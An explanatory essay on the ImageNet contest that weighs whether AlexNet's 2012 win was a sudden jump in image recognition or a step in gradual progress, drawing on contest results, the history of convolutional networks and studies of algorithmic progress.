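# Did deep learning cause a sudden jump in image recognition, or speed up gradual progress?

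## Image recognition before and after 2012

Image classification is the task of naming what a photograph shows. A program receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour, and returns a category such as "leopard" or "steel drum". The task is difficult because the numbers vary widely between pictures of leopards, depending on pose, lighting, distance and background.

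In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in the field's leading contest under the team name SuperVision. Their program, now called AlexNet, failed on about 16% of the test photographs. The best rival failed on about 26%, about the same as the previous year's winner. Within two years nearly every team in the contest had switched to networks of the same kind. People still disagree about whether machines' ability to recognise images jumped in 2012, continued its gradual improvement, or began to improve faster.

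### The ImageNet contest

The contest drew its pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers built to cover most English nouns. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts, according to the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The researchers collected pictures from image search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each one showed. The organisers checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five labelling errors.

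From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), on 1,000 of these categories. An older European contest, PASCAL VOC, had used 20 categories and about 20,000 images. For 2012 the ImageNet organisers supplied 1,281,167 labelled images for training, 50,000 more for checking progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels they withheld. Teams ran their programs on the test images and sent the answers to a server for scoring. Park, Liu and colleagues, in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (2017), count 35 entries in 2010, 15 in 2011, 29 in 2012 and 172 in 2016. A workshop in 2017 marked the last round, according to ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017).

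In 2011 the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories, dropping ones such as "New Zealand beach" because they had added a task that required programs to locate the object. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds, then kept the list and the test images the same through 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues still treat all the years as comparable because the number of categories and the amount of data hardly changed.

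### Top-5 error

Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so each image has only one label. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a program that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The organisers therefore let each program give five answers per image, and counted a failure only when none of the five matched the label.

Formally, let image $i$ have the correct label $C_i$, and let the program return the labels $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{i5}$. Set $d_{ij} = 0$ if $c_{ij} = C_i$, and $d_{ij} = 1$ otherwise. Over $N$ test images,

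$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d_{ij}.$$

If a program labels the strawberry photograph apple, strawberry, lemon, fig and pomegranate, in falling order of confidence, the five values of $d$ are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their minimum is 0, so the image adds nothing to the error. If "strawberry" had come sixth, all five values would have been 1 and the image would have counted as a failure. AlexNet's official error rate of 16.42% on a test set of 100,000 images means that none of its five answers was right for 16,420 of them.

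The stricter top-1 error is the share of images for which the program's first answer is wrong. On the 2010 test images, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0% and a top-1 error of 37.5%. The organisers also tried a third measure, which penalised mistaking one dog breed for another less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

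### Hand-designed features, Fisher vectors and a linear classifier

Before 2012, the strongest programs worked in separate stages, most of which people had designed by hand. Xerox Research Centre Europe's winning entry in 2011 is a good example.

The program first samples thousands of small, overlapping patches of the image and computes a descriptor for each. The standard descriptor was SIFT, which the computer scientist David Lowe had developed years earlier. It uses 128 numbers to record the direction and strength of brightness changes within the patch. This stage involves no training. Lowe chose this design because the direction of an edge stays much the same through many changes in lighting and viewpoint that alter the pixels.

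Next comes the summary. Thousands of descriptors in no particular order are of little use to a classifier, which needs one list of fixed length per image. The Fisher vector supplies it. Beforehand, the designers fit a set of $K$ bell-shaped clusters to descriptors from many training images, which gives them a dictionary of typical patches. For a new image with descriptors $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, the program then computes for every cluster $k$

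$$G_k = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t(k)\,\frac{x_t-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the cluster's centre and spread, $w_k$ is its share of all descriptors, and $\gamma_t(k)$ is the probability that descriptor $x_t$ belongs to it. In words: for each kind of typical patch, by how much and in which direction do this image's patches differ from the norm? A similar formula does the same for the spread, and the program joins all the results end to end. With 256 clusters and descriptors shortened to 64 numbers, the Fisher vector has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 entries. At four bytes an entry, 1.2 million such vectors fill nearly 160 gigabytes, and the Xerox team put some effort into compressing them.

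Finally, a linear classifier turns the vector $v$ into answers. It has one list of weights $a_c$ for each category $c$ and computes the score $a_c \cdot v + b_c$, where $b_c$ is a constant. The five categories with the highest scores are the program's five answers. The Xerox team set the weights with a support vector machine, a procedure that searches for weights that make images of a category score higher than all other images by a clear margin. Only this stage uses the labels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) call Fisher vectors a powerful but "shallow" representation in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*.

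### A network trained from pixels

A convolutional network takes in the pixels directly. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. In AlexNet's first layer, each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The program lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The layer has 96 filters, and because each one is reused across the whole image, 34,848 weights are enough to produce 290,400 output values.

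The program then replaces every negative value with zero and shrinks some of the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The second layer applies its own filters to the maps from the first, so it responds to combinations of simpler patterns. Several such layers feed into fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The final layer produces 1,000 numbers, one per category. The program converts these into probabilities and gives the five most probable categories as its answers.

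The weights start random. During training, the program processes a batch of labelled images, compares its probabilities with the labels, and uses an algorithm called backpropagation to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the result. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that brings the probabilities closer to the labels. The labels therefore shape every layer, including the filters applied directly to the pixels. After training, AlexNet's first-layer filters picked out edges at particular angles and blobs of particular colours. Nobody had specified the edge filters, but they measure something close to what Lowe had built into SIFT.

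Both methods combine human design with learning from data. The Toronto team chose the number of layers and the filter sizes in its convolutional network, and lowered the learning rate by hand whenever progress stalled. Convolution also relies on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. In the older method, the dictionary behind a Fisher vector is learned from data. The methods differ mainly in how they use labels, which influence only the final scoring in the older method but also determine the description of the image in a convolutional network.

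LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits by 1990, but most vision researchers doubted that the approach would ever work on ordinary photographs. In a prologue to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group. The stated reason was that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

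### AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with 60 million parameters (adjustable weights), most of them in the first fully connected layer. A network that large can memorise its training set, even one of 1.2 million images. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe two main ways they reduced this overfitting. They trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which made the training set 2,048 times larger, though the resulting pictures overlapped heavily. They also used dropout, then a recent invention. For each training image, dropout sets the output of every unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half, so that no unit can depend on the presence of particular others. Without dropout the network overfitted badly, though using it roughly doubled the number of training steps.

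The team trained the network on graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for computer games and carry out many simple calculations in parallel. The network was too large for the three gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia GTX 580, so they split it across two. About 90 passes through the training data took five to six days.

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" also reports how much some of AlexNet's parts contributed. Rescaling neighbouring outputs cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Using a larger network on two GPUs instead of a smaller one on a single GPU also cut it by 1.2 points, and overlapping the neighbourhoods in the shrinking step cut it by 0.3. Removing any of the middle convolutional layers raised top-1 error by about two points. Each of these effects is much smaller than the ten-point gap between AlexNet and its closest rival. The paper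 does not test the whole approach at a much smaller scale, so we cannot tell from its results how much the approach itself contributed.

Sources give several different figures for AlexNet's 2012 result, all of them correct. A single network had a top-5 error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered the error to 16.4%, the team's best score using only the contest's own training data. Another entry reached 15.3% by adding two networks that had first been trained on a much larger ImageNet release of 15 million images. The runner-up scored 26.2% without extra data, so the like-for-like comparison is with 16.4% rather than 15.3%.

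### The winners from 2010 to 2017

The errors below for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. Kaiming He and colleagues report the 2015 figure for their own winning entry, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) report the 2017 figure for theirs in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*. The 2016 figure comes from ImageNet's official results page. All figures are for entries that used only the contest's training data, except where noted in the table.

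| Year | Winning team | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and university partners | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Fisher vectors, linear classifier | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | Convolutional networks | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training data) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
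| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional networks | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research (ResNet) | Convolutional networks | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Convolutional networks | 2.99% |
| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | Convolutional networks | 2.25% |

For comparison, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error rate of 5.1% for the better human annotator on the same task.

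Chance had almost no effect on these numbers. The organisers resampled the test images and put AlexNet's error between 16.0% and 16.8% with 99.9% confidence. The change of categories is a more serious worry, because it happened between the 2011 and 2012 results. But the Toronto team also trained and tested their network on the 2010 images, for which the organisers had released the answers, and got an error of 17.0%. The best published result on those images was 25.7%, from a program that used Fisher vectors. With the categories held fixed, the gap is therefore 8.7 points, a little less than the table suggests.

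The later winners kept the convolutional network but changed its structure, mostly by adding layers. AlexNet had eight layers with weights, and the deepest of the 2015 networks had 152. Adding layers alone had stopped improving accuracy. When He and colleagues went from 18 layers to 34, the top-1 error rose from 27.9% to 28.5%. They then added shortcuts that add each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. The 2017 winners made a smaller change. Their network averages each feature map to a single number and uses those numbers to compute how much weight to give each map. Applied to a standard 50-layer network, this increased computation by 0.26% and brought accuracy close to that of a network with twice as many layers.

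### A jump, a change of pace and a change of method

Looking back, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that SuperVision "almost halved the error rate for recognizing objects in natural images" and set off an overdue paradigm shift. The first claim is about performance, and the second is about what researchers do. Accounts of 2012 often move from the first to the second, and then to a third about how fast progress was afterwards, without distinguishing them.

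A **jump** is a single advance far above the level predicted for that date by extrapolating earlier progress. Between 2010 and 2011, the winning error rate fell by 2.4 points. A straight line through those two results predicts 23.4% for 2012, and AlexNet's error rate was seven points lower. Whether seven points is a lot depends on how one measures progress, and two results are very little data for a trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the advance equaled less than ten years of earlier progress.

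A **change of pace** is a lasting change in the slope of the trend, and it can happen with or without a jump. If the error had dropped to 16.4% in 2012 and then gone back to falling by 2.4 points a year, it would have been 11.6% in 2014. If the yearly fall had instead doubled to 4.8 points from 2012 on, the error would have been 21.0% in 2012, 16.2% in 2013 and 11.4% in 2014. The 2014 errors are almost the same in both cases, but only the doubled rate gives any reason to expect faster progress after that.

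A **change of method** occurs when researchers replace one technique with another, in this case hand-designed features with convolutional networks. It doesn't imply a sudden jump or faster progress, since researchers may adopt a technique that only matches the old one because they see more room to improve it. A jump may also occur without a change of method, when someone gives an established technique far more data.

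Nobody disputes that the method changed. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all did, although good Fisher-vector entries kept appearing throughout. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point", referring to the arrival of large neural networks. They also describe "a steady reduction of error every year" in the winning entries from 2010 to 2014. These descriptions are compatible because the first is about technique and the second is about results. The dispute is over whether the fall in error in 2012 was a jump, and whether errors fell at a different pace from then on.

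## The view that 2012 was a sudden jump

The first evidence for a jump is the winner's lead over the other teams in the 2012 contest. Five of the six teams in the classification task built on Fisher vectors. The sixth, SuperVision, entered a convolutional network and won by nearly ten points. The table gives each team's best score without extra training data, as published by ImageNet (2012). The last column is for a second task, in which programs also had to mark where the object was.

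| Team | Approach | Top-5 error | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVision (Toronto) | Convolutional networks | 16.4% | 34.2% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | Fisher vectors from several kinds of descriptor | 26.2% | 53.6% |
| VGG (Oxford) | Fisher vectors plus object detectors | 27.0% | 50.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | Very long Fisher vectors | 27.1% | did not enter |
| Amsterdam | Fisher vectors from colour descriptors | 29.6% | did not enter |
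| LEAR and Xerox | Fisher vectors, simpler classifier | 34.5% | did not enter |

Tokyo, Oxford and the team from Xerox and INRIA (a French computer science institute) finished within 0.9 points of one another, while SuperVision led Tokyo by eleven times that much. When Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the 100,000 test images, the 99.9% confidence intervals for the three trailing teams overlapped. Tokyo's ran from 25.71% to 26.65%, and the Xerox and INRIA team's ran from 26.60% to 27.52%.

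The three groups built their systems differently but reached similar error rates. Tokyo used four kinds of descriptor and tried four ways of combining the scores, with errors between 26.2% and 27.0%. Oxford trained an object detector for every category and fed the output into its classifier, which cut its error from 27.3% to 27.0%. Xerox and INRIA lengthened their vectors to about a million numbers per image. To people who see 2012 as a jump, these results suggest that the underlying method was close to its limit. The Xerox entry partly contradicts this, because a version with 64,000 numbers per image had an error of 33.4%, so longer vectors were apparently still helping a good deal. But making them about sixteen times longer only brought the system level with its rivals.

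The 34.5% at the bottom of the table deserves little weight. That team was testing a simpler classifier, which gives an image the label of the category whose average vector is nearest, and two of its four runs used the 2012 photographs only to compute those averages. The important comparison is with Tokyo. A later analysis by ImageNet found that SuperVision beat Tokyo on nearly all the categories, so its lead did not depend on the dog breeds that the organisers had just added.

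### Locating the object

In the localisation task, each of the program's five guesses consists of a label and a rectangle. A guess counts as correct if the label is right and the area the rectangle shares with the true rectangle is more than half the area the two cover together. SuperVision failed on 34.2% of the images and Oxford, in second place, on 50.0%. SuperVision won by 16 points even though it predicted the rectangle's position directly, which Russakovsky and colleagues describe as a weaker approach than the purpose-built object detectors that Tokyo and Oxford used.

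This second gap adds less to the case than its size suggests. A program that misnames the object also fails this task, so the gap partly repeats SuperVision's lead in naming. Among the images it named correctly, SuperVision placed the rectangle well in roughly 79%, against 68% for Oxford. Oxford's result was also not the best from older methods. In 2011, the task's first year, the University of Amsterdam beat a single rival with an error of 42.5%, on a somewhat different list of categories. It did not enter the task in 2012. Amsterdam's program placed the rectangle well in at least 83% of the images it named correctly, a higher share than SuperVision's. The 2012 advance over the best earlier result was about eight points, and it came from better naming.

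### The stall in hand-designed features

In 2012 the best entry with hand-designed features had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winning rate of 25.8%. On this view, the older approach had stopped improving, and all of the advance in 2012 came from the convolutional network.

It is probably too strong to say that the other teams had stalled. The new dog breeds may have made the 2012 test harder, as Xerox's results suggest. Xerox's error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%, although the team reported that better training had improved its results by about 2% on the validation images, a separate set for checking progress. Amsterdam reported an error about 8% lower than its 2011 system's on the validation images, and its contest error fell from 31.0% to 29.6%. Teams further back were catching up quickly. Tokyo's error fell from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011, and its improvement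 in 2012 was as large as SuperVision's lead over it that year.

On the 2010 photographs, where the categories stayed fixed, Fisher vectors had lowered that year's winning error rate by 2.5 percentage points before AlexNet lowered it by another 8.7. The leading hand-designed systems were still improving, but AlexNet's gain was more than three times their total gain on those images since the contest began.

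### How quickly the teams switched

In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined (21). Entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 81 in 2013 and 123 in 2014, according to *Where have we been* (Li and Deng, 2017), a retrospective by two of ImageNet's founders.

The move to convolutional networks, which nearly all teams had made by 2014, also lowered their error rates. Russakovsky and colleagues list 18 teams with a classification result in 2013. Half of them beat the 16.4% that had put SuperVision about ten points ahead of every other team in 2012, and all but two beat the 25.8% that had won in 2011. Oxford's error rate fell from 27.0% in 2012 to 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014, when it entered networks with up to 19 layers. Amsterdam's fell from 29.6% to 14.3% and then 12.1% over the same years.

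By the summer of 2013, the prominent researcher Yann LeCun was already describing the older approach as past. In slides dated 23 July, he gave the mainstream design for object recognition, which used fixed features and a separate classifier, the dates 2006 to 2012 (LeCun, 2013). He had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s, so he was not a neutral observer, but companies were also investing in the new method. Within months of the contest, Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton and his two students had formed.

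Switching to a convolutional network did not guarantee a good score. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists one such network with an error of 26.4% and another with 26.7%, no better than Tokyo's Fisher vectors a year earlier, although both teams also submitted stronger entries. A third network got 99.5% of the images wrong. In the contest's new object detection task, where programs had to find every object in a picture, Amsterdam won in 2013 with hand-designed colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. Teams had to copy a particular way of building and training the network, and some got it wrong at first.

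### What vision researchers expected

Before anyone had trained a large network on ImageNet, colleagues of Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, doubted that the algorithms of the day would gain anything from so many pictures. In 2007 a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history that draws on her memoir. When her team presented ImageNet at the main computer vision conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster rather than a talk.

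The first two contests gave sceptics little reason to change their minds. Li recalls that the 2010 winner was only slightly better than the best work elsewhere, and that after the 2011 contest she began to wonder whether the project had failed. She had no hopes for neural networks, which she says most of her colleagues saw as a "dusty artifact". Krizhevsky and colleagues, who worked on neural networks, recall the same attitude in their prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

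Li had planned to skip the Florence conference where the organisers were to announce the 2012 winners, but she booked a flight when she saw AlexNet's score. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, LeCun stood up after Krizhevsky's talk, which drew a packed room, and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

These recollections were written down years later, by or about people who knew how the story had turned out. The organisers' slides from the 2012 workshop are much more restrained in tone, and nothing in them marks 2012 as a break, though slides leave out what people said in the room and hosts have reason to be even-handed. In *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012) showed the best error falling from 0.28 in 2010 to 0.26 in 2011 and 0.16 in 2012. They gave SuperVision a 25-minute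 slot, the same as Oxford and Tokyo. Under "promising techniques" they listed a coding scheme for 2010, Fisher vectors for 2011 and convolutional networks for 2012. They also asked whether to hold a contest in 2013 at all. Two years later, after nearly every team had changed its method, much the same group of people, writing with Russakovsky, called 2012 "a turning point for large-scale object recognition".

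Some people outside mainstream computer vision had seen signs of the change. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee's blog post from the summer of 2012, before the contest, describes a neural network spread over 16,000 processor cores. The employee thought that extra computation alone had improved the results well beyond the previous state of the art.

### Surprise as evidence of a jump

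Researchers' quick adoption of deep learning and their surprise at the 2012 result don't by themselves show that performance jumped. Teams can switch methods quickly without a jump, and the surprise could have been about which method won. Li and Deng list "breakthroughs in object recognition" among the outcomes they had expected from ImageNet, and the return of neural networks among those they hadn't. In *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015), machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence writes that the 2012 entry was far better than all previous attempts and used a technique that the field had neglected.

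Someone who believes in the jump can reply that expert surprise is evidence about the trend. Besides the two contest results, people in the field knew their own unpublished scores, the results on other benchmarks, and how much a good new idea usually improved results. Their expectations were in effect an extrapolation from all of this, so if they expected about 25% and saw 16%, the result was well ahead of the trend as the best-informed people understood it.

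None of these accounts contains a numerical forecast for 2012, so we have to infer expectations from what people did. Strong teams spent the year on refinements, some worth only a fraction of a point. It is hard to believe they would have done so if they had thought a ten-point gain was within reach. Even Li, who had as much reason as anyone to hope for fast progress, was wondering whether her project had failed.

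In 2012 people were surprised by both the winning score and the method behind it, but either surprise could have happened without the other. If a program with Fisher vectors had scored 16.4%, nobody would have been surprised by the method, but the score would still have been astonishing, because three strong rivals all scored around 27%. If a convolutional network had scored 26%, vision researchers would have been amazed that it could compete at all, but there would have been no jump. Li's recollections separate the two surprises better than most, since her doubts after 2011 were about the scores and her remark about the dusty artifact was about the method.

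The reply does show that 16.4% was far from what most vision researchers expected. It is less clear that they were well placed to judge, because few of them were following neural networks, and those who were seem to have been less surprised. LeCun also said "This is proof" in Florence, which suggests that the result confirmed something he had long believed. An extrapolation that left out neural networks would have missed any gains from them, even if they had been improving steadily. The surprise is therefore good evidence about the trend in hand-designed features, but it is evidence about image recognition as a whole only if neural networks had shown no comparable sign of progress before 2012.

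## The view that 2012 was one step in gradual progress

Neural networks had been improving long before 2012, though nearly all of that progress was on images much smaller than photographs. People who see AlexNet as one step in gradual progress argue that convolutional networks got better over about thirty years at reading digits and recognising toys and traffic signs, and that ImageNet was the first large public test on which anyone tried one. If so, the winning error rate fell sharply in 2012 because a method that had improved gradually was entered late.

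### Reading digits

The engineer Kunihiko Fukushima described the ancestor of these networks, the neocognitron, in 1980. It alternates two kinds of layer, which work much like AlexNet's filters and shrinking steps.

Fukushima simulated three such pairs of layers on images of 16 × 16 pixels and presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, in random positions. By the end, each digit activated its own output cell, even when he distorted it or added noise. He published examples rather than an error rate. The network recognized all ten digits only with carefully chosen settings, and his computer didn't have enough memory for a larger network.

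The neocognitron learned without labels by strengthening the connections of cells that already responded strongly. LeCun instead used backpropagation, so the labels shaped every layer. Hinton and two colleagues had published their influential paper on backpropagation in 1986, according to MIT Technology Review. LeCun spent a year in Hinton's Toronto group before joining Bell Labs in 1988, according to Understanding AI.

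At Bell Labs, LeCun's team trained its network on 7,291 handwritten digits, again at 16 × 16 pixels, and tested it on another 2,007. The digits came from zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* gives the result as 95% correct. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, report a 1% error rate when the program could reject about 9% of the digits as too uncertain. The team stressed that its method relied more on learning and less on hand-designed preprocessing, which is also how people later explained AlexNet's success.

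By 1998 the group had a seven-layer network, LeNet-5, and a larger test called MNIST, with 60,000 training digits of 28 × 28 pixels. LeNet-5 got 99.2% of the test digits right, according to Papernotes' *LeNet*. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reports that a bank cheque reader built on such networks was processing several million cheques a day. So the method was in large-scale commercial use 14 years before the ImageNet result, but most researchers had lost interest in it. In 2000 the organisers of the main neural network conference pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

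### Training on graphics processors

Ordinary processors were too slow to train convolutional networks on large photographs. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, moved the calculations to a graphics processor and made them 3.1 to 4.1 times faster. They wanted to increase speed rather than set an accuracy record, and they tested the program on small images from the MNIST digits and a set of 94 Latin characters, according to OpenGenus' *High Performance CNN for Document Processing*.

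Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* notes that others followed in 2009 and 2010. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke sped up training about a hundredfold, and wrote in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors* that this made large natural images feasible. Others had therefore thought of using these networks on photographs before the Toronto team, which was the first to win a large public contest with one.

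The most successful group before Toronto's was at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, where Dan Cireşan worked with Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, published in 2011 by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, reported the best published results on three standard tests. The error rate was 0.35% on MNIST, less than half of LeNet-5's; 2.53% on NORB, a set of 96 × 96 pixel pictures of toys; and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories. The paper called computing speed "still a limiting factor".

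In 2011 and 2012 the group also won contests in reading Chinese characters, tracing nerve cell membranes in microscope images and finding dividing cells in breast tissue. It won another contest in recognising German traffic signs, where the organisers gave the same test to people, so its results can be compared with theirs.

### The German traffic sign contest

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues ran the road sign recognition contest at a neural network conference in 2011, more than a year before AlexNet's win, and described it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They took 51,840 images of signs, in 43 classes, from about ten hours of video filmed from a car. The images varied from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels, and many were dark or blurred. Each physical sign appeared in 30 images, taken as the car approached. The organisers put all 30 in either the training set or the test set, so a program couldn't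 score well just by recognising a sign it had seen in training. They kept 12,630 images for the test.

More than 20 teams entered an online first round. According to Cireşan, IDSIA won it with 98.98% accuracy by combining convolutional networks with simpler networks trained on hand-designed features. For the final, the team dropped the hand-designed features and used more convolutional networks.

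Each network took a colour image scaled to 48 × 48 pixels. It had three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 1.5 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. Training one network took about two hours and training the whole set took about 50 hours, so there were roughly 25 networks. The program randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled every image on each training pass. The Toronto entry a year later also used GPU training, random distortion and a combination of several networks.

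| Entrant | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA | Committee of convolutional networks | 0.54% |
| Best person | | 0.78% |
| Average person | | 1.16% |
| Sermanet and LeCun | One convolutional network | 1.69% |
| CAOR | 500 decision trees, hand-designed features | 3.86% |
| Organisers' baseline | Linear classifier, hand-designed features | 4.32% |

The figure for the average person comes from 32 volunteers, who each classified about 400 images by clicking one of 43 buttons. Some volunteers may have had harder images than others, so the organisers gave eight people the same 500 practice images and asked the best of them to classify the whole test set, over several sessions. That person made about 99 mistakes and the IDSIA networks about 68. If the two had been equally accurate, a gap this large would have occurred by chance about once in 70 tries.

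A lead of about 30 images in 12,630 is narrow, and the test did not suit people particularly well, because they saw unfamiliar, blurry cut-outs with no road around them. Over 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly at low resolution, where the digits run together. More than 15% of the networks' errors came from a single diamond-shaped sign. Half its images were so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. The organisers note that people have no difficulty with that shape.

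The gap between the networks and the hand-designed features matters more to the dispute about 2012 than the gap between the networks and people. In 2011, the best program with hand-designed features made seven times as many errors as IDSIA's. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the runner-up's error was only 1.6 times SuperVision's, so by this measure convolutional networks had already won by a larger margin in 2011. LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition* also dates the field's "huge breakthroughs" to the period from 2011 to 2015, which begins before AlexNet.

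But the hand-designed entries in the traffic sign contest were not very strong. One was the organisers' own baseline, and the other used features the organisers had supplied. None of the three leading teams came from the groups that led the ImageNet contest with Fisher vectors. The organisers found it "striking" that a linear classifier that needed little computation got 95.68% right, since a car has limited computing power, and they did not conclude that hand-designed features were obsolete.

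### Grace's study of six fields

Another argument for gradual progress is that software usually improves gradually. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected records of progress in six fields to see whether algorithms improve smoothly or in jumps. She wanted to know partly because this might indicate how abruptly a future AI could improve itself. The fields were logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning.

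Grace called the study a collection of "first glances". She ran few new analyses and mostly relied on contest results, ratings and published records. She used contests rather than retrospective accounts where she could, because people looking back tend to pick problems on which progress was fast. She also tried to separate the effects of better algorithms and faster hardware, and concluded that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware.

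Her main finding on the shape of progress was that improvements "tend to be incremental, forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, and the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Progress varied much more from year to year. Some new versions of one optimisation program brought more than five times as much progress as others. On some satisfiability problems, the time needed fell to a tiny fraction of its earlier level within two years, while on others it hardly changed.

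In machine learning, Grace looked at speech transcription, parsing, translation, face recognition and object recognition. Her object recognition data came from the older PASCAL VOC contest, and she had no series of ImageNet results. She found that machine learning had made "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" over recent decades, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. Her figures for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, look uneven. Accuracy was 60 to 77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The tests may not be comparable, but if they are, most of the gain came between 1989 and 1992.

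Grace discusses the 2012 ImageNet result in the study under the heading "Anecdotal Evidence on Jumps in Vision Progress". She quotes a 2013 email in which LeCun calls the result a "smashing victory" that "stunned" the vision community. LeCun says the method was "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)", and he credits the success to a very efficient GPU program and eight months of trying things out. Either side can use this email, because LeCun thought the method was old but the result was a shock.

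Grace's study is evidence about what usually happens, so it gives some reason to doubt any claim of a jump until there are data for that case. It can't establish whether 2012 was an exception, and Grace herself listed 2012 among the possible exceptions. Her sample was also small. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022), which draws on 57 textbooks and 1,137 papers, reports that earlier claims about algorithmic progress often rested on inadequate data or a narrow set of problems. AI Impacts, which Grace went on to lead, later added a note to its summary of the study saying that nobody had updated it since 2013 and that machine learning had generally progressed faster since then.

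In 2021, Grace still thought that gradual progress was common. In an interview, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, she told Daniel Filan that programs often take decades to get from the level of weak human performers to the best, though she said she had not checked this systematically. Chess programs took about 50 years.

### Sceptics in 2012

Some researchers accepted that the ImageNet result was impressive but expected little to follow from it. One was Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University whom Grace quotes. He wrote that startling improvements sometimes occur, such as Hinton's contest win. But he thought that usually a trivial method does fairly well, a moderate amount of work brings a clear improvement, a great deal of data and tuning brings a bit more, and then progress becomes very slow. His example was software that extracts facts from news stories. A student's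 program reached about 40% accuracy in 1979, and some 35 years later the best systems reached about 65%.

Davis wrote in 2012 that most vision software, with important exceptions, levels off "considerably below human abilities". Image classification turned out to be one of the exceptions. By 2015, the contest's winning entry had a lower error rate than the better human annotator.

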